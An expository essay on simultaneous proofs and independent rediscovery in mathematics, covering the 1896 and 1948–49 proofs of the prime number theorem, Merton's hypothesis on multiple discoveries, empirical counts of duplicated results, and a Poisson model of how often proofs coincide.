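# Simultaneous Proofs and Independent Rediscovery in Mathematics

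## What counts as an independent proof

Mathematicians who know nothing of each other's work sometimes arrive at the same result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved the prime number theorem in 1896. Scholars have been collecting such cases for well over a century, mostly because they bear on whether a discovery depends on the person who made it or would soon have been made by someone else. A case helps answer that question only if the mathematicians worked independently and reached the same result, and a good many reported cases don't meet both conditions.

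A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a proof is a chain of logical steps leading to it from accepted starting points. A conjecture is a statement that people suspect is true but that nobody has proved or refuted. It is well-posed if it is precise and known to the field, so that one proof or one counterexample would settle it. A definition fixes what a word means, so it can be useful or useless, but nobody can prove or refute it. A framework is a set of definitions, with basic theorems about them, that lets people ask questions they could not have stated before. Calculus, with its derivatives and integrals, is an example. Checking whether two people proved the same theorem is usually easy, but deciding whether they built the same framework is harder because they may have divided the subject in different ways.

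The terms for duplicated discoveries come from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) used "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people make independently. A "singleton" is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group made. Merton also distinguished near-simultaneous discoveries from those in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. In mathematics, two proofs are simultaneous if each side finished before it could have learned of the other's result, and the later proof is a rediscovery if its side did not know of a result that had already existed for years.

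Merton believed that multiples were the normal case. In a 1961 passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". His evidence included scientists' worry about priority, which he attributed to their expecting a rival close behind. In Brooke's summary of this view, a singleton is a multiple that somebody forestalled. Put that strongly, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, since any lone discovery can be explained as having forestalled others. It therefore matters which pairs of discoveries really were independent, and two episodes in the history of a single theorem show how hard that can be to judge.

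### Two proofs in 1896

Primes are the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers grow, and the prime number theorem gives the rate: the ratio of π(x) to x/log x approaches 1 as x grows, where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and log x is the natural logarithm of x. Up to a thousand there are 168 primes, while x/log x is about 145, a ratio of 1.16. Up to a million the figures are 78,498 and about 72,382, a ratio of 1.08. Up to a billion the ratio is 1.05. The ratio approaches 1 slowly, and counting primes cannot prove that it will continue to do so.

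Two mathematicians also reached the conjecture itself independently. According to Goldfeld's *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed the pattern in 1792 or 1793, when he was fifteen or sixteen, and Adrien-Marie Legendre published a version in 1798. Legendre eventually estimated the number of primes up to x as x/(log x − 1.08366), while Gauss used the integral of 1/log t. Both formulas imply the theorem, but Legendre's constant was wrong. Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in 1848 that if the correction to log x converges, its limit is 1. In 1852 he showed that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, stays between about 0.92 and 1.11 for all large x. J. J. Sylvester narrowed this to between 0.956 and 1.045 in 1892, and concluded that the full theorem would probably have to wait for someone as far above Chebyshev as Chebyshev was above ordinary people.

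The proof took four more years, and the two men who found it used a different approach, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1859. Riemann studied the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which also equals a product with one factor for each prime. He extended it to complex values of s (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and related the distribution of the primes to the function's zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0. He left much of this unproved. Roughly, a zero with real part β adds a ripple of height about x^β to a suitably weighted count of the primes up to x, whose main term is x. A zero with real part 1 would produce a ripple as large as the main term, so the prime number theorem can hold only if there is no such zero, and this condition is also sufficient.

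Both 1896 proofs, by Jacques Hadamard and by Charles de la Vallée Poussin, depended on showing that ζ has no zeros on the line Re(s) = 1. In outline, if ζ had a zero at 1 + it, then cos(t log p) would be close to −1 for most primes p. For those primes, cos(2t log p) would be close to +1, which would make ζ infinite at 1 + 2it. But ζ is infinite on that line only at 1, so the zero cannot exist.

Fletcher (2016), in *Two prime centenaries*, describes Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin as "working totally independently of each other", and nothing in the histories contradicts him. But both drew on Riemann's programme and on a theory of "integral functions" (functions that behave well on the whole complex plane) that Hadamard had published in 1893. Goldfeld lists that theory among the ingredients of the 1896 argument. De la Vallée Poussin therefore did not rely on Hadamard's proof, but he owed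 quite a lot to Hadamard's earlier work.

Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, calls the two proofs inevitable once Riemann had set out the plan. That may be right, but they did not come quickly. Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, quotes the mathematician Harold Edwards as saying that there was virtually no progress for thirty years after Riemann's paper, then a burst of results within ten years.

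### The elementary proof, 1948–49

The proofs of 1896 relied on complex analysis, the calculus of functions of a complex variable, to prove a fact about whole numbers. Many people wondered whether there was an "elementary" proof, meaning one that avoids such tools, even if it is intricate. G. H. Hardy, the leading British number theorist, told an audience in Copenhagen in 1921 that this seemed to him "extraordinarily unlikely". In 1948 Atle Selberg, a Norwegian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Paul Erdős, a Hungarian visiting there, found one. Goldfeld knew both men and collected their letters, so the events can be traced almost to the day.

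Selberg had the starting point. Let ϑ(x) be the sum of log p over all primes p up to x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that ϑ(x)/x approaches 1. In March 1948 Selberg proved, by elementary means, that

ϑ(x) log x + Σ (log p) ϑ(x/p) = 2x log x + O(x),

where the sum runs over primes p up to x and O(x) stands for an error no larger than a fixed multiple of x. He called this the fundamental formula.

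By April Selberg had deduced from the formula that a + A = 2, where a is the lowest value that ϑ(x)/x keeps approaching as x grows and A is the highest. The theorem is true exactly when both equal 1. Take a large x at which ϑ(x) is close to ax. At each smaller number x/p, ϑ is at most about A times x/p, and because the terms (log p)/p add up to roughly log x, the sum in the formula is at most about A·x log x. The formula then forces a + A to be at least 2. Starting from an x at which ϑ(x) is close to Ax gives the opposite inequality. Selberg now needed only to show that a and A were equal, but he could not do so for some months.

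Erdős learned of the formula by accident. Around the beginning of July, Selberg showed his friend Paul Turán a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes and mentioned the formula along the way. He did not tell Turán how to prove the formula or what he hoped to do with it. While Selberg was in Montreal to get a visa, Turán lectured on the Dirichlet proof to a small group that included Erdős, and passed on the formula as well.

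Selberg came back to the Institute on Thursday, July 15, and learned that Erdős was using the formula to study gaps between primes. Selberg did not object, but he tried to put him off. In a 2005 interview, published in Baas and Skau's *The Lord of the Numbers*, he recalled telling Erdős of a counterexample, a function that satisfies a similar formula without behaving as the theorem requires. He had not told Erdős that this function sometimes decreases, which ϑ never does, and he admitted that this had been "a little dishonest".

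Erdős went ahead anyway. By Friday evening or Saturday morning he had proved that for any fixed δ > 0 and all large enough x, the interval from x to (1 + δ)x contains at least cx/log x primes, where c > 0 depends only on δ. He told Selberg. On Sunday afternoon, July 18, Selberg combined this result with his own work to prove the prime number theorem.

Selberg (1949), in *An Elementary Proof of the Prime-Number Theorem*, sketches how to combine the formula with Erdős's result. The argument starts with a large number x where ϑ(x)/x is near a, and another, x′, where the ratio is near A. The formula implies that for most primes p the ratio at x/p is near A, and that for most primes p′ the ratio at x′/p′ is near a. Erdős's result gives enough primes in short intervals to choose p and p′ with x/p and x′/p′ almost equal. Since ϑ never decreases, a property that Selberg's counterexample lacked, its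 ratio cannot be near A at one number and near a at a slightly larger one unless a and A are equal.

On Monday Selberg told Erdős about the proof, and that evening the two presented it to a packed room. Over the following days they simplified it together. Later Selberg found a more direct proof that did not use Erdős's result. Erdős wanted a joint paper, on the model of Hardy's long partnership with J. E. Littlewood. Selberg refused, saying they had never agreed to collaborate, and proposed that each publish what he had done.

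Neither man's temperament made a settlement likely. Erdős had roughly five hundred co-authors over his life, while Selberg published one joint paper. Selberg's proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in April 1949. Erdős withdrew his paper from another journal after an unfavourable referee's report and published it that July.

The two printed papers agree closely on who did what. Erdős (1949), in *On a New Method in Elementary Number Theory*, credits Selberg with the formula and with deducing the theorem two days after hearing of Erdős's result. Selberg wrote that Erdős had obtained that result "without knowledge of my work, except that it is based on my formula". (Goldfeld's history gives the sentence in a shorter form, in which the result is "entirely independent".)

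A third account, by Ernst Straus, who was at Turán's lecture, is less reliable. Spencer and Graham print it in *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem* with the warning that Straus was much closer to Erdős. Straus wrote it in the early 1970s and compressed the events of several days into one. He also claimed that Selberg's paper leaves out Erdős's part in the first proof, but the paper's opening pages describe it.

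Later writers have described the episode in different ways. Whitty refers to "simultaneous elementary proofs". Beedassy (2009), in an entry on a website about primes, writes that the two men gave proofs "independently". The Cambridge textbook *The Prime Number Theorem* (2003) describes them as working "in cooperation", which Selberg flatly denied. There was a single first proof, which combined work by both men, one of whom had not meant to share his part.

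### Three tests

The episodes of 1896 and 1948 suggest three things to ask of any supposed multiple.

Two people count as having independently proved a theorem only if they proved the same statement. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin both proved the prime number theorem in 1896. In July 1948 Erdős proved a fact about primes in short intervals, and Selberg deduced the prime number theorem from it, so they proved different statements, one of which was a step towards the other. Since the theorem was already known, the new discovery in 1948 was an elementary proof of it. A second discoverer would also have had to find an elementary proof, because another proof by complex analysis would not have counted.

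One test of independence is whether either side could have known of the other's work, even without knowing the details of the proof. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, points out that a single bit of communication, the news that a problem has been solved, would be enough to explain a coincidence. The events in Princeton show that even less is enough. Selberg knew only that Erdős was working from his formula, and by his own account this made him start "very feverishly" on his own ideas. If two people reach a result in the same week because one heard that the other was working on it, they are not two independent samples of how long the problem takes. False information can also have an effect, since Erdős might have stopped if he had believed in the counterexample.

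Two proofs of the same result nearly always share some supporting work, so the useful question is how much they share and who had access to it. In 1896 the shared work was in print, and any competent analyst in Europe could have used it. The 1948 formula was unpublished, and Erdős had it only because Turán happened to mention it. Anyone can discover the last step independently when the supporting work is published, but relying on unpublished work ties the second person's proof to the first's.

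Whether two proofs were independent matters when judging how much difference one person made. If someone else independently proved a result soon after, the first discoverer brought it forward by only a short time. Had Hadamard not proved the prime number theorem in 1896, mathematicians would still have had it that year from de la Vallée Poussin. But without Hadamard's 1893 theory of entire functions, both proofs might have been delayed, and nobody knows for how long. An independent second proof therefore helps us estimate only how much time the final step saved, not how much the earlier work did.

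Erdős made an argument about this in a letter to Selberg in September 1948, writing that if he had known about a and A, "I would have finished the proof of PNT on the spot." If he was right, Selberg's deduction on July 18 brought the elementary proof forward by perhaps a few days. The same reasoning also reduces the importance of Erdős's result, since Selberg soon found a proof that didn't use it. But Selberg had seen Erdős's ideas by then, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable. None of the participants mentions anyone else who had the fundamental formula or was close to it. Selberg came to it through his own work on sieves, methods for estimating how many primes survive when one strikes out multiples. The formula probably accounts for most of the time he saved other mathematicians, and nobody quarrelled over it.

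Merton argued that a second discovery is redundant but not superfluous, because it helps confirm the first and makes other people more likely to notice it. He also warned against concluding from a list of successes that a discovery was inevitable. Historians usually know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell from two proofs in one year how many people could have given up on the problem without leaving it open for another generation.

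## Counts of duplicated theorems and what they leave out

Most attempts to measure how often discoveries coincide have started from a list of cases. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, five years after the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had raised the subject in an influential essay. Roughly two dozen of the entries are mathematical, including logarithms, the calculus, the method of least squares and non-Euclidean geometry, but also the decimal point and the circular slide rule. Few are theorems that two people proved within a year or two of each other, and several are whole theories. This seems to conflict with the idea that only well-posed conjectures attract duplicate solutions, though two dozen entries picked by hand can't show which kind of result people duplicate more often.

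Forty years later Merton complained that nobody had done much with the list. He named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had come upon the idea that different people make the same discovery independently, and said that writers kept restating it without taking it further. He and his colleague Elinor Barber studied a larger sample of 264 multiple discoveries, and he reported the first results in 1961. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and between four and nine in the remaining 34. These totals combine all the sciences, so they give no separate figure for mathematics.

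Merton and Barber also looked at how far apart the discoveries were. About a fifth of the multiples fell within a single year, while about a third stretched over ten years or more. Someone can independently find a result ten years later only if the first discovery has stayed obscure, since otherwise they would probably have read about it. A well-publicised result is rediscovered quickly or not at all, however long it would have taken to find without its first discoverer. The sample therefore tends to leave out long delays in the cases where the first discovery was widely known, so the gaps don't reliably show how long the world would have waited for a result without its first discoverer.

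In 1979 Frank Harary, an American who did much to establish graph theory, gave a shorter list of about a dozen independent discoveries he recalled in that field alone. Graph theory is the study of networks of points joined by lines. Whitty quotes his opinion that independent discovery "is probably more the rule than the exception", particularly in a field growing so fast. Whitty attributes this to the growth itself, because a new and expanding subject draws in many able people who then find the same basic truths independently. That explanation seems plausible to me only for young fields, and a dozen cases are weak evidence that independent discovery is the rule.

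Graph theorists had published thousands of papers by 1979, so a dozen duplicated results are a tiny part of the subject unless many more went unrecorded.

Some duplicate proofs certainly went unrecorded, or nearly so. One of Harary's cases is Kuratowski's theorem, which says that a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing exactly when it contains neither of two patterns: five points all joined to one another, or two sets of three points with every point in one set joined to every point in the other. (Extra points along the lines make no difference.) Orrin Frink and Paul Smith proved the theorem in the United States at about the same time as Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland, but their version was reduced to a one-line abstract in a bulletin. Whitty also credits Lev Pontryagin and Pavel Alexandrov in Moscow and Karl Menger in Vienna. Anyone who counted only full published papers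 could easily conclude that the theorem was discovered once, while a more generous historian would count four independent discoveries.

### Merton's hypothesis

Merton argued, roughly, that multiples are the rule because people in a field draw on the same published knowledge and tend to notice the same gaps. In his account, once the pieces needed for a result are available and enough people care about it, several will set to work. One publishes first, the others hear of it, and most stop. Historians then record one discoverer where they would have recorded three or four if the news had travelled more slowly.

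Scientists keep early work secret and rush into print to secure a claim, which shows the worry about priority that he offered as evidence of these unseen rivals. In a survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive. In the United States, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange existed partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then finding that somebody else had already done the work. In 1828, followers of the French social reformer Saint-Simon were already complaining that men of science worked in haste and isolation, troubled by the thought of a competitor.

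This shows that scientists fear being beaten, which is weaker evidence than Merton needed. Scientists can reasonably guard against a rare loss if it would wipe out years of work. The fear may also be concentrated among people working on famous problems, who have close rivals, so we may learn little from it about specialists whose theorems nobody else was looking for.

Merton's own warning about inevitability gives a second reason for caution, because nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If that number is large, a field can miss a result because too few people try. Merton concluded that a funding agency that gives only one grant per problem to avoid duplication will see fewer multiples, but may also see fewer solutions. He allowed that duplication could be wasteful on routine problems that anyone could solve with serious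 work.

He also had to account for people like Newton, whose work seems hard to replace. He answered that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. If a genius's discoveries had remained unknown, others would eventually have made them, but it would have taken a group of people, each finding a part. This answer preserves the hypothesis but weakens it. If it takes twenty people to replace one, the results may arrive one at a time over many decades, a much longer delay than when a rival finishes the same month.

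Whitty doubts that an account built on rewards and rivalry explains much about how mathematicians discover things. He also describes a singleton that needs no sociological explanation. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, proved a conjecture from 1977 about colouring the lines of certain networks. The proof was long, relied on a computer, and used advanced techniques that only a small group of people, who knew one another, could handle. Whitty considers the chance of a second proof that year "very remote". Merton could still reply that one of Fowler's colleagues would have proved it eventually.

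### The missing denominator

Even a long list of multiples doesn't show how common they are, because that also depends on how many discoveries had only one discoverer. None of the lists above includes those. The economist Clancy makes this objection to Ogburn and Thomas in *How common is independent discovery?*, arguing that their anecdotes establish that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do.

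The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came closer to a rate by asking scientists directly. In the spring of 1966 he surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and he published the results in 1974. He asked whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them by reaching their result first. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once and 16% said it had happened more than once. For their current research, 1.2% said someone had already anticipated it. Clancy gives no separate figure for the mathematicians.

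He then converts the 1.2% to a rate per project. If people are on average halfway through their current project, and the risk is the same throughout, the chance over the whole project is about double, or roughly 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist would need about forty projects to reach the 63% chance of at least one such experience that the other answers imply. That is a lot for someone in mid-career, so the true rate may be higher, or people may have counted partial overlaps when they looked back. By the same calculation, about a quarter would have had it happen more than once, but only 16% reported this. Perhaps people who have lost one race choose less crowded problems afterwards.

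The 1.2% figure is probably too low. Someone who had abandoned a project after being beaten to it would no longer have considered it current research, and would have answered the question about their next project instead.

Later researchers have found better denominators, but outside mathematics. Clancy describes a study by Hill and Stein of structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Nearly all of them deposit their finished models in a shared databank, which keeps the models confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins without relying on what either team later published. They found this overlap for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017, close to the rate Clancy derives from Hagstrom.

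Painter and colleagues came closer to counting ideas. They looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 and kept the 3,488 that appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy suspects that the true figure is nearer 2 or 3%, because one author may have used a new word in several papers. Of these studies, only this one provides any evidence about duplicated concepts, and that evidence is imperfect because most of the words came from other fields where the concept already existed.

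Two other studies produced far lower rates. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors regularly cite together, in the same brackets, as sources for one finding. He found 10,927 pairs, about one for every 2,700 papers. For patents, Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 in which the American patent office determined which of two applicants had invented something first. Clancy divides this number by 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%.

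The highest of these rates is more than 250 times the lowest, and much of the difference must come from what each study could detect. Bikard's method can detect a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. Patent disputes enter the data only if they reach a formal decision. None of these rates refutes Merton, because the studies count people who reached the same result at about the same time, whereas his claim concerns what would have happened later if the first person had never published. Clancy makes the same distinction and says he really wants to answer the second question.

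### Which duplicates get noticed

Historians study famous theorems far more closely than ordinary ones, so lists of duplicated theorems overrepresent the famous ones. Suppose a field has a thousand theorems, twenty of them famous, and a tenth of each kind have two discoverers, which makes two famous duplicates and 98 ordinary ones. If historians notice both famous duplicates and one in fifty of the rest, their list will have about four entries, half of them famous. Famous and ordinary theorems are equally likely to have two discoverers in this example, but a reader of the list might conclude that important theorems are far more likely to.

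Famous results may also really be duplicated more often. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for the rest. If so, a conjecture that everyone in a field recognises as important should draw more duplicate proofs than a theorem whose value becomes clear only after it is proved. The lists can't be used to separate this from the effect of historians' attention, because both produce a list full of famous results.

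Theorem names are no better a guide to independent discovery. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved that multiplication is commutative (the order doesn't matter) in every finite number system that allows division, but the theorem bears only Wedderburn's name. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott found the O'Nan–Scott theorem independently, while the Robertson–Seymour theorem is named after two collaborators.

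Other duplicates disappear before anyone can count them. In theoretical computer science, where conferences are the main place to publish, a programme committee that receives two papers with the same result may ask the authors to combine them, and the merged paper looks like an ordinary collaboration to later readers. Mathematicians who discover each other's work before publication often merge their papers voluntarily. Many people who are halfway to a proof when a rival's preprint appears abandon their own. Merton's hypothesis depends on these people, but a count of finished papers misses them.

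All of this makes the lists too short, but counting loosely related results as the same theorem can make them too long. In 1954 Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported that the most one can send through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in his 1956 doctoral thesis in Bratislava, and Whitty, who counts this as a multiple, notes that communication engineers seem to have taken the result for granted without proof. There were one, two or three discoveries here, depending on whether a special case or an unproved belief counts. Karl von Staudt and Thomas Clausen share credit for an 1840 theorem on the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in number theory, but Clausen's contribution was a ten-line notice and it is unclear whether he had a proof.

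The difficulty is greater with theories. Whitty cites the historian Thomas Kuhn, who examined the supposed simultaneous discovery of the conservation of energy and concluded that people had not all made the same discovery but had produced different pieces, which others soon put together. Whitty's remedy is to count individual theorems, whose statements can be compared line by line. But this method works best on the kind of mathematics that supposedly has more duplicates and worst on the kind that supposedly has fewer. A list might contain few duplicated frameworks only because its compiler couldn't recognise them.

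The researcher who counted "paper twins" writes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that some are more identical than others. He adds that his method depends on how scientists share credit, for instance when a journal prints two similar papers side by side. Such a method would find fewer twins in a field that credits only the first person to finish, even if duplication were just as common there.

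### What a proper count would need

Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind for mathematics, whether from conference mergers, from papers that describe another as "concurrent and independent work", or from arXiv, the server where most mathematicians now post preprints. Whitty observed in 2017 that nobody was answering such questions systematically. His article mentions about twenty multiples, chosen because they were interesting.

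A proper count would begin with theorems chosen before anyone knew whether they had a second discoverer. One could take a random sample of everything posted in a few branches of mathematics in a given year and sort the results into proofs of published conjectures, theorems nobody had asked for, and new definitions. Two specialists, working separately, would then search for other versions of each result and record whether these were equivalent, stronger, weaker or merely overlapping. They would also need to know when each side finished and roughly what each could have heard about the other's work. Finally, someone would have to ask the mathematicians involved, and others in the field, about merged papers and abandoned drafts, since the published record doesn't show them.

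If 5% of proofs of known conjectures and 1% of new definitions had a second discoverer, a study would need just under 300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At those rates, the sample would include about fifteen duplicated proofs and three duplicated definitions, so a few disagreements about whether two proofs or definitions are the same could change the result.

The best data on simultaneous proofs may already exist in the files of the committees for the main conferences in theoretical computer science. These committees receive several hundred papers at a time, in confidence and by a fixed deadline, and can see which ones prove the same result before most authors can. Their files are the closest thing mathematics has to the Protein Data Bank. They would include papers that had no duplicate, but not abandoned work, and they cover only one area of mathematics.

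## A probability model of coinciding proofs

Without such a count, one can still work out how often proofs would coincide by chance. The computer scientist Ken Regan tried this in 2011, in the blog post where Lipton made his point about a single bit of communication. Lipton had listed five pairs of people who proved a famous theorem at almost the same time, and was puzzled that a problem could stay open for decades and then be solved by two people at once. Regan compared this to buses arriving together after long gaps, though he admitted that he had not made the connection exact.

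Regan assumes that researchers work in isolation and models proofs of a given theorem as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random at a constant average rate. The chance of a proof next year therefore does not depend on the conjecture's age or on how many people have already proved it.

Let λ be the number of further proofs, not counting the first, that one would expect in a period of T years, so that the solving rate is λ/T a year. Let u be the independence window, the time after a first proof during which a second still counts as independent. Now cut the window into many tiny slices. A slice of length s has a chance of about λs/T of containing a proof. The chance that no slice contains one is a product of many numbers just below 1, and it approaches e^(−λu/T) as the slices shrink. The chance of shared credit is therefore

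1 − e^(−λu/T).

In Regan's example, λ is 0.5, T is 10 years and u is three months. The exponent is 0.5 × 0.25/10 = 0.0125, so the chance of shared credit is 1.2%, or about one in eighty. The chance nearly equals the exponent when the exponent is this small, so doubling λ or u roughly doubles the chance.

To apply the formula to real theorems, Regan and Lipton set u at one year, which they thought the mathematical community would be generous enough to accept. They took T/λ to be the time between when a problem was clearly formulated and when it was solved. Their five theorems had taken 37, 22, 6, 53 and 20 years, an average of a little over 27, which they rounded to 25. That makes the chance of shared credit about one in 25, or 4%.

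Lipton doubted that this was high enough, since coincidences seemed more common than that among the big results in the fields he knew best. He may have been right, but a 4% chance would also produce five pairs, on average, among about 125 prominent theorems, and he had not counted the theorems with only one prover. If each of a hundred prominent theorems has a 4% chance of having two provers, there is a 98% chance that at least one does. We should therefore expect some striking pairs, though their frequency might still need explaining.

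The two men also wondered whether they should look for a second proof up to a year before a given proof as well as up to a year after it, which would double the chance of finding one. This would count the proofs that have a twin rather than the theorems that have two provers. If four theorems in a hundred have two provers, there are 104 proofs, and eight of them, or 7.7%, have a twin.

### After the first proof

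Regan left the original prover out of λ because someone who has already proved the theorem can't also produce an independent second proof. But the wait for a first proof depends on everyone who is trying, including the person who succeeds. The rate of 1/25 a year is therefore an estimate for all the groups combined, and it is too high for the groups still working after the first proof.

Suppose five equally able groups have a joint rate of 1/25, or 0.04, a year, so that each has a rate of 0.008. When one finishes, the other four have a joint rate of 0.032, and the chance that one of them finishes within a year is 1 − e^(−0.032), or 3.1%. At the same joint rate, the chance would be 2.0% with two groups and zero with one.

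Groups seldom have equal rates. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, use the same random waiting times to study which scientists enter a race. In their model the groups' rates add up, the expected time to a solution is one divided by the total, and each group's chance of finishing first is its share of the total. The remaining rate therefore falls most when the group most likely to finish first does so. If one group has 60% of the joint rate of 0.04 and four others have 10% each, the chance of a second proof within a year is about 2.4%, compared with 3.1% for five equal groups.

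Economists have assumed exponential waiting times in their models of patent races since Loury's work in 1979. The assumption is convenient because past effort does not affect the calculation, and some data exist to test it in mathematics.

### How long conjectures stay open

Regan and Lipton's five theorems are a poor sample for estimating a solving rate. Each had two provers, and if some problems are easier than others, the easier ones are solved sooner and are more often proved twice. The sample is also very small. If waiting times are random in the way Regan assumed, five waiting times with this average are compatible with a true average of about 13 to 85 years, which would put the chance of shared credit between about 1% and 7%.

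Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a larger set. They found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. A constant solving rate of 1% a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. Three other families of curves fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette concluded only that they could not reject the constant rate. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, found that a similar list fits a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years. This means an average wait of about 169 years and a rate of about 0.6% a year.

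With a window of one year, these rates imply shared credit for at most 1% of famous conjectures, even before subtracting the first prover. But both lists probably overstate how hard conjectures usually are, since a conjecture settled within three years seldom becomes famous. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to settle. Those are also the conjectures most likely to get a second proof. They also thought that growth in the number of mathematicians throughout the period hid the true pattern.

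They also estimated the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks, roughly, whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one.) Their answer, 41%, matches the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years at a rate of 0.01 per year. But the problem was still open in 2012, and if the rate is constant, the first 41 years don't affect the chance of a later solution. On that reasoning the chance was closer to 11%, and 2024 passed without a proof. Few mathematicians would accept that four decades of work on a problem have no effect on its prospects, and several readers of the blog post objected to the model for that reason.

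### When a tool arrives

One of them was the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thought it "obviously wrong" to treat proofs by different people as independent random events. He wrote that problems go from intractable to reasonable mostly because someone has discovered other results that improve the available tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture about three-dimensional spaces, which Grigori Perelman proved. Perelman had no simultaneous rival, but Gowers thought Richard Hamilton's earlier work had made the problem much easier and a second discovery therefore much more likely.

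Another reader, Andy Parrish, had made nearly the same point two days earlier about one of Lipton's own pairs. In the 1980s, two people proved that a class of computations called NL has a certain symmetry. Nobody could have proved this before there was a formal definition of computation, then a theory of complexity classes, then an interest in NL itself. Parrish proposed a solving rate that rises with each step, so that the longer a theorem goes unproved, the more likely it is that several people will prove it at about the same time. A third reader called the assumption that theorems never become easier a depressing view of collective progress.

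Whitty later described Regan's model as "tongue-in-cheek", and Regan did not mind. He explained that he had been using Poisson processes in his chess research at the time and had borrowed the idea. Whitty himself suggested that an "unlocking idea" often stimulates simultaneous discovery, much as Gowers had argued.

A small change adds this to the model. Suppose the same five groups, each with a rate of 0.008 a year, learn of an unlocking result that raises each rate to 0.2. Their joint rate is now 1, so they should find a first proof in about a year. The other four groups then have a joint rate of 0.8, and the chance that one of them finds a second proof within six months is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Before the unlocking result, it would have been 1.6%. The average time from the first proof to the second falls from 31 years to 1.25 years.

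The long waits that Hisano and Sornette measured are consistent with this. If the decisive tool for each conjecture turned up at random, after 99 years on average, and the groups then needed about one more year, the waiting times would look almost exactly like those from a constant solving rate of 0.01 a year. Yet a third of the conjectures would have a second proof within six months of the first. How long conjectures stay open is therefore a poor guide to how often people prove them twice, which depends on the solving rate at the moment of the first proof.

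A mixture of easy and hard cases also helps with Lipton's puzzle. Suppose a tool has just unlocked one theorem in five, and the other four keep the old rate. Within a six-month window, about 7.9% of all theorems have a second proof, and more than four-fifths of these are unlocked ones.

Whitty argues that "big machinery", meaning long and technical theories that few people master, should instead make simultaneous proofs rarer. In the model, such a theory might raise one group's rate to 1 a year and leave the other four at 0.008. The first proof arrives about as quickly as when all five groups have the tool, but the chance of a second within six months is only about 2.8%. Whitty also mentions Polymath, a series of online projects in which many mathematicians work on one problem together. Merging five groups into one could leave the joint rate unchanged, but no other group would remain to find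 a second proof.

Merton's 264 multiples give some evidence that solving rates differ. If every discovery had the same expected number of discoverers, and they worked independently, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution. A Poisson distribution fitted to his 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three predicts about 13 with four or more, but his list has 34. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared this list with a set of 1,434 historical multiples and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and found that all three contain more large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts.

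They found the same in a fourth set, which they built themselves from 12,564 influential papers. They counted papers as multiples if each had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. This test is much looser than requiring proofs of the same theorem, but the other three sets don't depend on it.

Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent events, but that doesn't quite follow. A mixture of easy and hard discoveries would produce the same excess even if every discoverer worked alone. The evidence does count against a single solving rate for all discoveries. Compilers of lists may also be more likely to notice a discovery with five discoverers than one with two, which would exaggerate the excess.

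### Faster news

Mathematicians can now post a preprint on arXiv and reach their rivals the same day. A second group has less time to finish before it hears of the first proof, so u is shorter and coincidences should be rarer. In the unlocked example, shortening u from six months to two weeks lowers the chance of a second independent proof from 33% to 3%.

In practice u can't shrink that far, because it starts when the first group has its proof, and the group still has to check the argument and write it up, perhaps over several months, before posting anything. Preprints remove the wait for a journal but not that work. If writing up takes four months and rivals hear nothing in the meantime, the chance of a second proof is still about 23%.

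Faster communication can also raise the rate of coincidences. If only two of the five groups hear of an unlocking result soon after it appears, and one of them finds the first proof, the chance of a second within six months is about 11%, compared with 33% when all five hear at once. ArXiv spreads tools as quickly as proofs, so it could raise or lower the rate overall.

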